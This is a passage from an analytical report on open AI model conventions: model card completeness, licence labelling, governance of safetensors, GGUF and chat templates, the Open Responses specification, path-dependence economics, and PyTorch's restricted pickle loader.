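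Separate tokens for instructions and data would go further, because outside text could then never contain the tokens that carry commands. The model would have to learn two vocabularies, and existing tokenizers would be incompatible. Zhan and colleagues also cite a US patent on the approach, granted to the company Preamble in October 2024, which may make it harder to adopt as a shared convention.

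## Model cards: what publishers declare about a model

A model card is the documentation page that comes with a release. It affects what people know about the model but, unlike tokenizers, templates and roles, it doesn't affect how the model runs, even if the card is empty or wrong.

### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model come with a document of one or two pages. Companies had released face recognition systems that worked badly for darker-skinned women, and the errors came to light only after the people affected reported them. The proposal has nine sections:

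| Section | What the publisher describes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that could change performance |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why that way |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing it |
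| Training data | The same for the training data, or a minimum if it is confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests |

The main new idea was to break results down by group. One example card covered a program that detects smiles in photos. When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other people, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. The card listed uses such as finding cheerful photos as suitable and detecting emotions as unsuitable.

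Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended outside audits in addition to cards.

### What the card became on Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, the card is the repository's README.md file. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes it as free text for people and a header of labelled fields that the hub's software reads. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* uses camembert-base, a French language model, as an example. The card's header lists the language as French, the licence as MIT and the training dataset as Oscar, and the hub classifies the model accordingly.

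The table shows what happens to those three fields and to four other parts that a card can have:

| Part of the card | What the hub's software does | What a visitor sees | Documented check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Adds the model to a category | French | None |
| Licence | Lets people filter by licence | MIT | None |
| Datasets | Links to the dataset's page if it is on the hub | Oscar, as a dataset used in training | None |
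| Task | Chooses a demonstration box for the page | For example, text generation | The editing form accepts only valid task names |
| Base model | Links to the base model and infers how this one differs | For example, "quantized" and the original's name | None |
| Evaluation results | Displays the scores | Scores, sometimes with a source | Only for results with a "verified" badge |
| Free text on uses and limits | Displays it | The whole text | None |

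The check on the task field only ensures that the name exists, so a publisher can still choose the wrong task.

Evaluation results are the exception. In the older format, a publisher enters a score and can name its source. The card for the language model Yi-34B, for instance, listed a score of 64.59 on a reasoning benchmark, with a public leaderboard as the source. For the newer format, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes several badges. "Verified" means the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service, "source" means there is a link to logs or another outside source, and "community" means somebody has proposed a result that the publisher hasn't yet accepted.

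Software also writes parts of many cards, and in one case this put the person making the card at risk. Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, has a tool that loads a model to describe it. Digregorio and colleagues found that if the model file was not a valid ZIP archive, the tool silently switched to joblib, a loader based on pickle. Users could not tell from the file's extension which loader would run, because the tool chose it based on the file's contents. Since version 0.13.0, the tool uses joblib only if the user allows it with the `allow_pickle` setting.

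### How complete the cards are

Estimates of how many models have a card differ widely. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found cards for 67% of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), published five months earlier, reports that over 60% of models had none. The two papers probably defined a card differently. Laufer and colleagues seem to have counted any text, since their shortest card has 11 characters.

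A card's content matters more than its existence. Liang and colleagues carried out the largest early study of content, analysing 32,111 cards in 2024. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that study's main result as notable deficiencies in how publishers described limitations and evaluation. A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), scored 100 cards in 11 categories. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs, but more than 80% had nothing on how to interpret the model's behaviour.

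Most risk sections in model cards say nothing substantive about risk. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined 64,116 cards with a risk section and found no substantive risk information in 54,448 of them (85%). In 52,983 of these, the publisher had left the template's request for risk details in place. *RiskRAG* (2025) gives the same count of unique risk sections and puts the total number of cards at about 450,000 in July 2024. It concludes that 86% of cards mention no risks, but it counts only cards without a risk section. Including cards whose risk section has no substantive information raises the share to about 98%.

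Far fewer risk sections were empty in 2022, when 367 of 4,546 (8%) lacked risk information. The likely reason for the increase since then is that more publishers now start from a template that includes the heading and leave the section blank.

Popular models do better. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on January 11, 2026:

| What they looked for | Share of models |
|---|---|
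| Any model card | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-related content | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

The safety figure is generous because the researchers searched for keywords, which can appear in a general warning that a model "may generate harmful content". They complain that publishers often give such warnings without saying what they tested or when the model failed.

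Among these 500 models, downloads barely predicted how many governance-related keywords a card contained. The publisher mattered much more. Meta and Google used many of these keywords, and Qwen used few. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models, found that popular models' cards were more likely than others to have code examples and links to papers. It didn't examine sections on limitations or intended use separately. Together, the two studies suggest that popularity is associated more with instructions for using a model than with warnings about it, but neither shows that a better card attracts more users.

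### Licence labels and base-model links

In a model card's one-line licence field, a publisher may declare broader permissions than it can give. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular language model that 1,656 applications on GitHub use. The model is labelled Apache-2.0, a permissive licence that allows nearly any use. But nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no declared licence, and three require anything derived from them to keep the dataset's licence.

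Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering". That may be too strong, because the law isn't settled on whether a trained model inherits the terms of its data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which they cite, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. The Apache label could therefore be lawful, but users can't tell from a label alone whether it has a sound basis.

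Many licence labels also come without the licence text. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache require anyone who passes the work on to include that text and preserve notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among GitHub applications with the same kinds of label, 74.2% had both. The missing text leaves users with little to rely on if somebody disputes their right to use a model, even though most publishers who choose "MIT" presumably mean it.

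Other fields are often empty. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). More than half of the entries for licence, and for how a model was derived from its parent, were blank. Where they could follow licences from parent to child, 34.8% of the patterns they saw were incompatible, most often because the child's licence allowed commercial use and the parent's did not.

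They predict the missing fields from the setting names in config.json and the repository's tags. This identified the type of model correctly in 97.7% of tests and increased the number of family histories they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. Such predictions are useful for finding related models but less useful for licences, because correctly guessing which licence the publisher would have chosen doesn't give anyone permission to use the model.

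False information about a model's origin could do more damage than missing information. A re-publisher can name Meta's model as the base of an unrelated or altered one, and the hub will display the link. A user who follows that link to compare templates, as Fogel recommends, will compare the file with the wrong original. There seem to be no published measurements of how often re-publishers name a false base model.

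### Do readers and software act on cards?

Model cards can reduce misuse only if publishers disclose limits and intended uses, readers or software act on that information, and it stays with the model when people copy or modify it. Disclosure is weak for most models and uneven even among popular ones.

There is some evidence that good risk information helps people who read it. *RiskRAG* describes a tool that drafts risk reports for models. In its user study, developers, designers and media professionals became better at identifying risks and choosing countermeasures. But these participants had a carefully prepared report and wanted to avoid harm. A warning does not help against someone who wants to cause harm. Chae and colleagues say it is still unclear whether better documentation reduces misuse, and suggest comparing misuse rates across models with more and less complete documentation.

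Software acts on very little of what a card contains. The hub uses the licence for display and search. If a publisher marks a model as not for all audiences, visitors see a message they can click through. None of this stops a person who has the files from running them for a forbidden purpose.

Some publishers limit how a model may be used in its licence, as in Meta's Llama licence and the OpenRAIL licences, a family written for AI models. Google and Alibaba instead have separate use policies for Gemma and Qwen. Chae and colleagues left Qwen's policy out of their count of models with use policies because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Including them would nearly double the share of models with a use policy, to about 40%, but the policy is unlikely to change what users do if they never see it.

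Chae and colleagues also doubt that courts would enforce many of these policies. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to without clear notice. Qwen's models mostly come under the Apache licence, which grants broad rights that a separate policy can't easily take back. Copyright, the basis of most such licences, may not cover model weights at all. Publishers usually can't see how people use a model after downloading it. The researchers still defend use policies, arguing that shared norms can influence behaviour even without lawsuits and that hubs can remove models repeatedly linked to misuse.

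When developers build a model into an application, the application's licence also tends to omit the restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* traces 232,270 chains from dataset to model to GitHub application. Licences written for AI models, which often restrict use, carried over from model to application in only 4.2% of cases. For StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence did not use an AI model licence.

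The 96% may include developers who broke no rules, because the study identified applications by finding code that loads a model by name. Such an application may not contain the weights, and its MIT licence may cover only its own code, while the model's terms still apply to whoever downloads the model. Still, someone who reads only the application's licence won't learn of those terms. By contrast, permissive licences carried over from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but this is weak evidence of care because developers usually choose permissive licences for applications anyway.

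An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. The figure is lower than the later study's 96% loss, probably because it is a share of all steps, including those that started from a permissive model.

A gated download, which makes users accept terms or request access first, would solve part of the legal problem, because users could no longer claim that they hadn't seen the terms. Chae and colleagues similarly recommend requiring users to acknowledge safety information before downloading, but they have no data on the effects. If one person who accepted the terms uploads the model elsewhere without a gate, everyone else can also download it there without accepting them.

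### What happens to the card when a model is copied

Most models on the hub build on other models, so a card's warnings can reach later users only if re-publishers repeat them or link to them. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of them. These changes mainly replaced restrictive licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, with permissive ones, such as Apache and MIT. Gemma's licence requires re-publishers to pass on a copy of the agreement, so at least some of these changes probably violate the original terms.

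Derivative models' cards were also shorter, averaging about half the length of their parents' cards, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models had cards whose wording showed that software had generated them. Length is a crude measure, because someone who has only compressed a model may need just a few lines and a correct link to the original. A short card is a more serious problem if the link is missing or if further training has changed how the model behaves.

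Models republished with their safety training removed are the hardest to label. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories linked to this practice between January 2024 and early March 2026, including 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement.

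10a Labs found the repositories largely by searching for keywords, which means many of the publishers had labelled their models openly. The search would have been much more likely to miss an altered model with an ordinary name and card, so the results can't show how common misleading labels are. Tracing worked fairly well within the sample, where only 6.3% of repositories had no identifiable base model. However, each altered model had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, usually under other people's accounts. If the hub removes one repository, the copies can remain, and their links may lead to a deleted page.

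Copying the original card in full would make matters worse here, because its safety results describe a model that refuses certain requests, and the altered model no longer does. Ordinary further training can cause the same problem, since it may unintentionally weaken safety behaviour. The derivative's card should therefore keep the licence terms and the link to the base model but replace the test results.

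Chae and colleagues propose a model card template that asks publishers which other models influenced theirs, including through generated training data, and how their model behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. They acknowledge that publishers have reasons to present their models favourably, and suggest independent audits and checks by hubs, much as Mitchell and colleagues did eight years earlier.

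### Declarations and evidence

A benchmark score that a publisher types into a model card is a declaration, which rests on the publisher's word. A log of the test or a run on Hugging Face's own computers is evidence, because another person can check it without relying on that word. Even a verified score is evidence only about that benchmark, so it can't show that a model is safe for a use the benchmark didn't cover.

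Signatures provide evidence about who made a file. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a short value, the signature, from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since. This check would expose a re-publisher who altered a signed template or card while claiming to pass on the original, but a card that was inaccurate when it was signed would still pass.

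Publishers don't seem to sign model documentation routinely. Chae and colleagues list signed cards as future work. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes a research tool that produces a signed record during training, including the datasets and the computing environment. Such a record is stronger than a signature added afterwards, because software captures the details as training happens. Neither group measured how many publishers sign their models.

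A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their versions and licences. An AI bill of materials extends this to models and datasets. Erfan and colleagues generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using a tool from the security organization OWASP. The tool scores completeness by multiplying the share of fields filled in each category by a weight, adding up the results and subtracting a penalty if important fields are missing. The average scores work out as follows:

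| Category | Maximum points | Average share filled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic description of the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |
| Total before penalty | 100 | | 57.0 |

The average final score was 54.31, which implies a penalty of about 5%. The perfect score for required fields is unimpressive because the tool can supply some of them itself, such as the serial number and format version. The model card category, which includes limitations and safety risks, scored lowest.

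These bills of materials add structure but hardly any new evidence. The tool gathers what is already in the repository, so it copies any wrong licence in the card into the bill. The structure lets a company search thousands of models at once, for example to find every one with no declared training data.

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. According to Chae and colleagues, a provider can meet this duty by following the EU's code of practice, which contains a Model Documentation Form intended to work like a model card. The form's subjects include training data and its origin, capabilities and limitations, copyright, and intended uses and restrictions. Like a model card, the form is the provider's own declaration, but the legal requirement gives the provider more reason to be accurate.

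Chae and colleagues report that the code's signatories include major AI developers, but this doesn't show how many open models have a completed form. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (November 2026) notes that earlier work found much of the information the Act requires missing or incomplete on Hugging Face. It also reports finding no broad study of how people on the hub interpret or respond to the Act.

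Many open models don't need the form. The duty to inform companies that build on a model generally doesn't apply if the model has a free and open-source licence, unless the EU considers it a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A licence that restricts harmful uses may not count as free and open-source, so a publisher who adds restrictions could have to provide more documentation than one who permits every use.

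## Who decides the conventions

Unlike most conventions for open models, the EU's documentation form is backed by a law. Companies and small groups of maintainers chose nearly all the others, which then spread to everyone else through popular tools.

### How a choice becomes a convention

The table gives one decision for each of the main routes. "None known" means published accounts of the decision don't mention a consultation, though there may have been one.

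| Route | Decision | Who made it | Users' part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library's default | Transformers saves new models in safetensors | Hugging Face | Advance notice, and a delay until more people could open the files |
| A hub's rules and warnings | Publishers may upload pickle files, which the hub scans and labels | Hugging Face | None known |
| A widely copied model | Qwen 3.5's chat template rejects a system message that isn't first | Alibaba | None known |
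| A dominant programming interface | Applications label messages system, user or assistant | OpenAI | None known |
| An engine's supported formats | llama.cpp adopts GGUF in place of its earlier formats | llama.cpp's maintainers | A public proposal that anyone could comment on |

GGUF had the most open process of the five. It began as a GitHub proposal by philpax, *ggml : unified file format*, which described two incompatible formats then in circulation, one of which had already gone through three versions. llama.cpp tries not to depend on other people's software, so a simple custom format seemed more likely to be accepted, though one reply conceded that an existing format would normally be the obvious choice. The consultation was real, but it reached only developers who follow GitHub discussions. People who run models in a desktop program would probably never have heard of it.

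Users can also shape a convention without anyone asking them. Alibaba's Qwen team thought its original way of encoding marker text was correct, but switched to a less safe one because other developers were used to it.

Hugging Face made two of the five decisions and has employed the llama.cpp team since February 2026. It can also bring a format that began elsewhere to more users. In September, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) announced that the company's library could run GGUF models efficiently, so developers who had never used llama.cpp could load GGUF files with code they already knew.

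### What moved when safetensors changed hands

On April 8, 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organization that hosts open-source projects. Hugging Face described the new arrangement, which works out as follows:

| | Before | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark, repository and governance | Hugging Face | Linux Foundation |
| Day-to-day leadership | Two Hugging Face maintainers | The same two people |
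| Becoming a maintainer | No formally documented route | A documented route, open to anyone |
| File format and programming interfaces | | No change |
| Defaults in Transformers and on the hub | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |

The code was open source, so anyone could already copy it. The trademark matters because if two incompatible versions were both called "safetensors", users would have trouble knowing which one a file followed. Hugging Face can no longer decide alone which version can use the name, and it can't close the project to outsiders if its business plans change.

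The transfer did less to spread technical control. The two maintainers remain on the project's Technical Steering Committee, and Hugging Face didn't announce how many other members it has. One of them, Luc Georges, also represents safetensors on the foundation's technical advisory committee, according to PyTorch. Outsiders now have a written procedure to follow, in GOVERNANCE.md and MAINTAINERS.md, but the existing leaders still do most of the work and know the code best. It would take a few years of new maintainers from other companies to show that control had spread.

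The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) presents the move as a security improvement. In it, Georges argues that the extra exposure will strengthen the library's security guarantees. This is possible, since more developers may now read the code, but neither organization announced a new audit, and a change of owner doesn't alter what a safetensors file can contain.

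Hugging Face, not the foundation, also still controls the decisions that made the format common, including what Transformers saves by default, which files the hub accepts and how the hub labels them. If Hugging Face favoured another format, safetensors could lose its position without any change to its specification.

PyTorch belongs to the same foundation but has its own maintainers, who decide what its save function does. They are listed publicly, with Alban Desmaison as lead core maintainer, and are expected to fix urgent problems and share their meeting minutes (PyTorch, 2026). PyTorch's rules separate technical decisions from business ones and reserve no seats for companies, so that nobody can "buy their way into" control. Safetensors has its own governance documents, so this protection doesn't automatically extend to it.

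### Who governs llama.cpp and GGUF

Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, still leads it with the same team, and Hugging Face now pays for their work. In *GGML and llama.cpp join HF to ensure the long-term progress* (2026), Hugging Face promises them "full autonomy and leadership on the technical directions and the community". *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026), a report by the Japanese technology publisher gihyo.jp, also describes the project's structure as largely unchanged.

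That structure gives a few people the final decision. Under llama.cpp's *CONTRIBUTING.md*, from shortly before the move, contributors have no special privileges, collaborators look after particular parts of the code, and maintainers merge changes once the people responsible for that code approve. Maintainers may refuse to review a proposed change, or close it, "for any reason". This rule is understandable because maintainers have to look after whatever they accept, and according to the same document, most of the work on a feature comes after it is merged.

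The GGUF specification, *gguf.md* in the ggml repository, allows any community to invent its own metadata fields if it puts its name in front of them, which prevents two groups from using one name for different things. The document doesn't specify how popular a field must be to become standardized or who judges that, so in practice the decision belongs to whoever can merge a change to it.

People can therefore experiment with GGUF without permission, but they can't change its official definition without the maintainers. Unlike safetensors, GGUF isn't backed by a foundation. llama.cpp is not on the PyTorch Foundation's April list of hosted projects, or on the October list from the Agentic AI Foundation, which is also part of the Linux Foundation. The llama.cpp team's autonomy depends on a promise from its employer.

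Outsiders disagreed about how much to trust that promise. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, was optimistic because Hugging Face had been a good steward of Transformers. Some commenters under the announcement were less trusting. One said that similar takeovers of open-source projects never end well, and another predicted that people would eventually need a Hugging Face login to compress a model. These fears are speculative, but putting the project under a foundation could have eased them more than a promise in a blog post.

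The project has since made its changes easier to follow. Bevenius (2026) announced version 1.0.0 on November 13 in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*. According to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026), the team committed to marking incompatible changes more clearly because more developers now build on its libraries. Those developers will get better warning of the team's decisions but will not vote on them.

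### Nobody governs chat templates as a whole

Hugging Face chose Jinja templates in 2023. Each publisher writes its own template, re-publishers can edit it, and each engine decides how to run it. No organization approves templates or has the authority to make every engine run them in a sandbox.

In March 2026, Gerganov said that local models often work badly with coding agents because they rely on a long chain of fragile components "developed by different parties", which makes the whole system hard to consolidate (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was talking about reliability, but the same division makes security repairs difficult. For instance, when llama-cpp-python's developers repaired their template code in 2024, the repair did not protect SGLang.

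Role names now have something closer to a governing body. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced on October 22 that OpenAI had contributed Open Responses, a specification for how applications communicate with models, based on OpenAI's Responses API. According to *Open Responses for the Open Source Community*, a shared version exists because each provider represents messages and tool calls slightly differently. Open Responses lists Hugging Face, vLLM, Ollama, LM Studio, Nvidia and AWS among its backers.

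Open Responses' *Technical Charter* (2026) gives technical control to a committee initially made up of the project's maintainers. Each member has one vote. Half the members must attend for a meeting to make decisions, and a simple majority is usually enough. The committee can also make a contributor a maintainer by majority vote. To change the charter, it needs a two-thirds vote and approval from the company within the Linux Foundation that holds the trademark. This procedure is much clearer than llama.cpp's, although control again starts with the people already doing the work.

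Open Responses' *Specification* defines the structure of a message but leaves each server to convert the conversation into whatever internal form its model needs. For an open model, the chat template does this conversion. If an application sends a message labelled "system" to two servers that both follow the specification, one server's template might give the message its own marker, while the other's adds the text to the user's turn. The specification also has no rule about which role takes precedence if their instructions conflict. Whoever trains a model still decides that, and the committee has no power over the training.

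The foundation's other nine projects include a protocol for connecting models to tools and a sandbox for running agents' code, but none of them governs chat templates.

### The case for informal control

Informal control lets developers change formats quickly. llama.cpp's developers replaced three file formats in five months, while people were still discovering what a format for local models needed to contain. If a committee had standardized the first one, it would have made a mistake permanent, or at least much slower to fix. Security repairs can be quick too, as when Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings in the 2023 safetensors audit within weeks.

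Setting conventions informally also lets developers judge a format by using it. Programs could already read Safetensors and GGUF before anyone called them standards. Taking part is easy too, because anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change.

These are good reasons to let developers design new formats informally, but weaker reasons to leave security to the same process. Working software shows that a convention handles ordinary files, but not that it is safe with malicious ones. For example, llama-cpp-python rendered ordinary templates correctly but let malicious ones run commands. Speed also helps much less when several independent groups must act to fix a problem, as when each engine has its own template code.

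Formal governance can keep the advantages of informal conventions. Open Responses kept its public repository and open contributions when it adopted a charter. Under its specification, the committee is supposed to consider features for standardization after they gain broad adoption. Companies can still experiment first, as usual, but the committee is now responsible for deciding what becomes standard.

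### The case against it

Critics can point out that the people who set conventions usually have no duty to weigh security. Hugging Face, for example, could treat its misleading display of GGUF templates as a website issue and leave it unchanged. A company that wants more downloads, or a volunteer who wants to support a new model quickly, has reasons to postpone an inconvenient safeguard.

A foundation doesn't automatically create that duty, though. Open Responses' charter makes the committee responsible for policies on reporting security problems, but it doesn't require a security review before the committee adopts a feature. Hugging Face paid for an audit of safetensors when no foundation was involved. Its reputation gave it a reason to care about security, but that incentive is weaker for obscure problems, such as tool markers that a publisher forgot to declare as special tokens, than for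 those that attract publicity.

Another objection is that the risks fall on other people, such as those who download a publisher's pickle files. Defenders can answer that users are free to choose safer tools, and that most publishers of popular new models have already stopped using pickle without anyone forcing them. This is a fair point about weights, but safetensors also loaded faster, so users had a selfish reason to want it. Encoding marker text safely offers ordinary users no such benefit, and the unsafe default is still nearly universal three years after Hugging Face added an option to turn it off.

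People harmed by a decision also cannot appeal it. If llama.cpp's maintainers reject a proposal, no higher authority has to hear the complaint. Critics can copy the open-source code and run their own version, which works for a programming dispute. But a convention is useful because other people follow it, so a safer version of GGUF would protect almost nobody if other people's tools didn't read it.

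Informal appeals sometimes succeed. When Google's security team declined to fix a flaw in Keras, the researchers went to the Keras developers, who fixed it. The appeal worked because the researchers knew whom to ask and the developers happened to disagree with Google's team. Open Responses has a somewhat better arrangement, because a committee member can refer an unresolved vote to the manager that the Linux Foundation's company provides. Users who aren't on the committee can't do this.

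On balance, informal control seems adequate when the team that makes a mistake can also repair it, as with the official safetensors library. It works badly for problems that involve several teams, most of which arise in chat templates and special tokens. A shared body would therefore be most useful if it wrote a short set of rules requiring engines and publishers to run every template in a sandbox, declare every structural marker as special, and encode outside text so that it can't produce one. These rules don't belong to any existing project, whereas the projects that the foundations have taken over already had owners.

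### What public bodies have done

Government agencies have mostly recorded problems and formats. The US government's vulnerability database has an entry for the template flaw in llama-cpp-python, which helps companies learn that they need to update. The UK National Archives lists GGUF in its registry so that archivists can identify the files. Neither agency is responsible for deciding how the formats should work. The EU has gone further by requiring model providers to supply documentation, but its requirements cover what a provider discloses, not how its files load.

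There seems to be no ISO or IEC standard for safetensors, GGUF, chat templates or role names. In the release announcing the transfer, the Linux Foundation quotes its chief technology officer for AI calling safetensors a "de facto standard". Open Responses borrows some habits of formal standards, such as giving fixed meanings to capitalized words like MUST and SHOULD. A server complies with the specification if it implements all of it, with or without additions of its own. But the specification is still published by a project, and companies follow it voluntarily.

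Several other changes are only planned. Hugging Face intends to add formal support in safetensors for more kinds of compressed weights, including those compressed with two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ. It also hopes to make new models in Transformers available in llama.cpp with almost a single click. That would reduce the need for strangers to convert models, a step in which they can alter a template. But Hugging Face gave no date for this, and people would still compress and re-upload models for other reasons.

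### Developers and hubs outside the US

Chinese and European developers mostly use the same conventions as American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models follow OpenAI's ChatML format and Hugging Face's file layout, because a model that works immediately in existing software is easier to adopt. Hubs also spread conventions when they copy repositories. OpenCSG, a Chinese hub, can import repositories in bulk from other sites, and each one keeps its configuration, template and any custom code.

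Some developers and hubs set their own rules where compatibility matters less or where they have enough influence to be followed. ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, has its own warnings about custom code. The French developer Mistral publishes some models in its own layout, and vLLM added support for it. Qwen can change how a system message works for everyone who builds on its models. If a smaller developer tried the same thing, its model probably wouldn't run.

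Non-US companies have also started to join the bodies that govern shared projects. Huawei, Lenovo and Hitachi were among 97 new members that the Agentic AI Foundation announced in February 2026, and Alibaba contributed an agent sandbox to the foundation in October. Open Responses has to accept participants regardless of their competitive interests, but the company that holds its trademark is registered in Delaware, so a developer in China would be relying on an organization subject to US law. Neutral governance here means independence from any one company, which Alibaba's head of development infrastructure gave as the reason for handing over the sandbox.

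## What it costs to change a convention

A team with the authority to change a convention may still hesitate, because the change can break files and programs that people already use. PyTorch's developers wrote a safeguard more than two years before they turned it on by default. llama.cpp's developers replaced their file format in 2023 and stopped supporting the old one. Economists have argued since the 1980s about why some changes are much harder than others.

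### The typewriter argument

Path dependence means an outcome depends on earlier choices, not only on what would work best today. It often comes from network effects, where a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use it.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the idea famous with the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout while trying to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with this layout, and other designs soon avoided jamming altogether. But touch typing, which appeared late in that decade, was a method for QWERTY keyboards from the start. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too.

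David gives three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of the system have to match (here, the keyboard and the layout the typist has memorized), the system has to get cheaper to use as it spreads, and people's investments in it have to be hard to reverse. Manufacturers adapted their machines to typists because switching to QWERTY keys was cheap, while relearning a layout was expensive for typists.

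Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, describes a model that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1989. People arrive one at a time and choose between two techniques. The benefit of each technique depends on how many people have already adopted it:

| Earlier adopters of that technique | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of technique A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Benefit of technique B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

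The first person would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A. The second person finds A slightly better than before and B still at 4, so they choose A too, as does everyone after them. Although each choice is reasonable, the group does worse than it could have. The ninety-first person gets 19, but would have got 31 if the others had all chosen B.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that this result holds only if people can't see ahead and nobody promotes B. An owner of B could sell it below cost to the first 30 people and make the money back later. They also argued that a bad outcome isn't inefficient if fixing it would cost more than it gained. For the typewriter story, David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard, Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found those experiments dubious and cited studies that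 put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

Puffert, whose own work defends path dependence, replies that people choosing a new technology usually can't foresee which one will turn out better. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won because of who taught typing. David later acknowledged that it is difficult to judge how much path dependence matters, because this means comparing actual history with a hypothetical one.

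The claim that a model convention causes harmful lock-in rests on four premises: its parts must fit together, it becomes more useful as it spreads, leaving it takes a lot of money or effort, and a better alternative exists that is worth the switch. Liebowitz and Margolis mainly dispute the last premise.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is weaker in one respect when the benefit of switching is security. The seller of a faster typewriter can profit from persuading people to switch, but much of the benefit of a safer file format goes to strangers who download the file, and the publisher who would have to do the work may gain nothing. Hugging Face did promote safetensors by offering free conversion and faster loading, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict, but few companies have both a hub and a reputation to protect.

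### How the restricted loader works

Pickle easily satisfies the first two premises, since files and loaders have to match and everyone's tools could read it. Whether it satisfies the other two depends on how many models need features that only pickle has. PyTorch's restricted loader is a rough test of this, because it reads pickle files but blocks most of what pickle can do.

The ordinary pickle loader will import any function that a file names, if the user has it installed. The restricted loader never imports anything. It looks up each name on an approved list and stops with an error if the name isn't there. According to PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the original list contained basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, plus PyTorch's own types for tensors and their storage. These are enough for a typical weights file, which is a dictionary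 that maps each layer's name to its numbers.

The error message lists two fixes. The user can turn the protection off, which "will likely succeed" but lets the file run any code, or approve the item that caused the error, either for the whole program or for a single loading operation. PyTorch also provides a function that lists a file's unapproved names beforehand, but it misses types created only during loading, including some number types from NumPy, a common numerical library. A user who chooses approval may therefore have to approve several items one after another, whereas turning the protection off takes a single word.

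Approving a function carries its own risk, because a file can then call it with any arguments. PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the protection off for old files that contain a whole network object instead of just its weights.

### From option to default

PyTorch added the restricted loader in version 1.13, released on October 28, 2022, as an option that was off by default (PyTorch, 2022). Version 2.4, released on July 24, 2024, began to show a warning whenever a program loaded a file without turning the option on or off (PyTorch, 2024). In the warning text, which appears in *Add warning for weights_only*, PyTorch announced that the default would change and advised people to turn the protection on for any file they didn't fully control.

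Kellas and colleagues date the change of default in version 2.6 to November 2024, but PyTorch (2025) dates that release to January 29, 2025. The earlier date probably refers to PyTorch's nightly test builds, which changed first. The whole process took 27 months, including six months of warnings.

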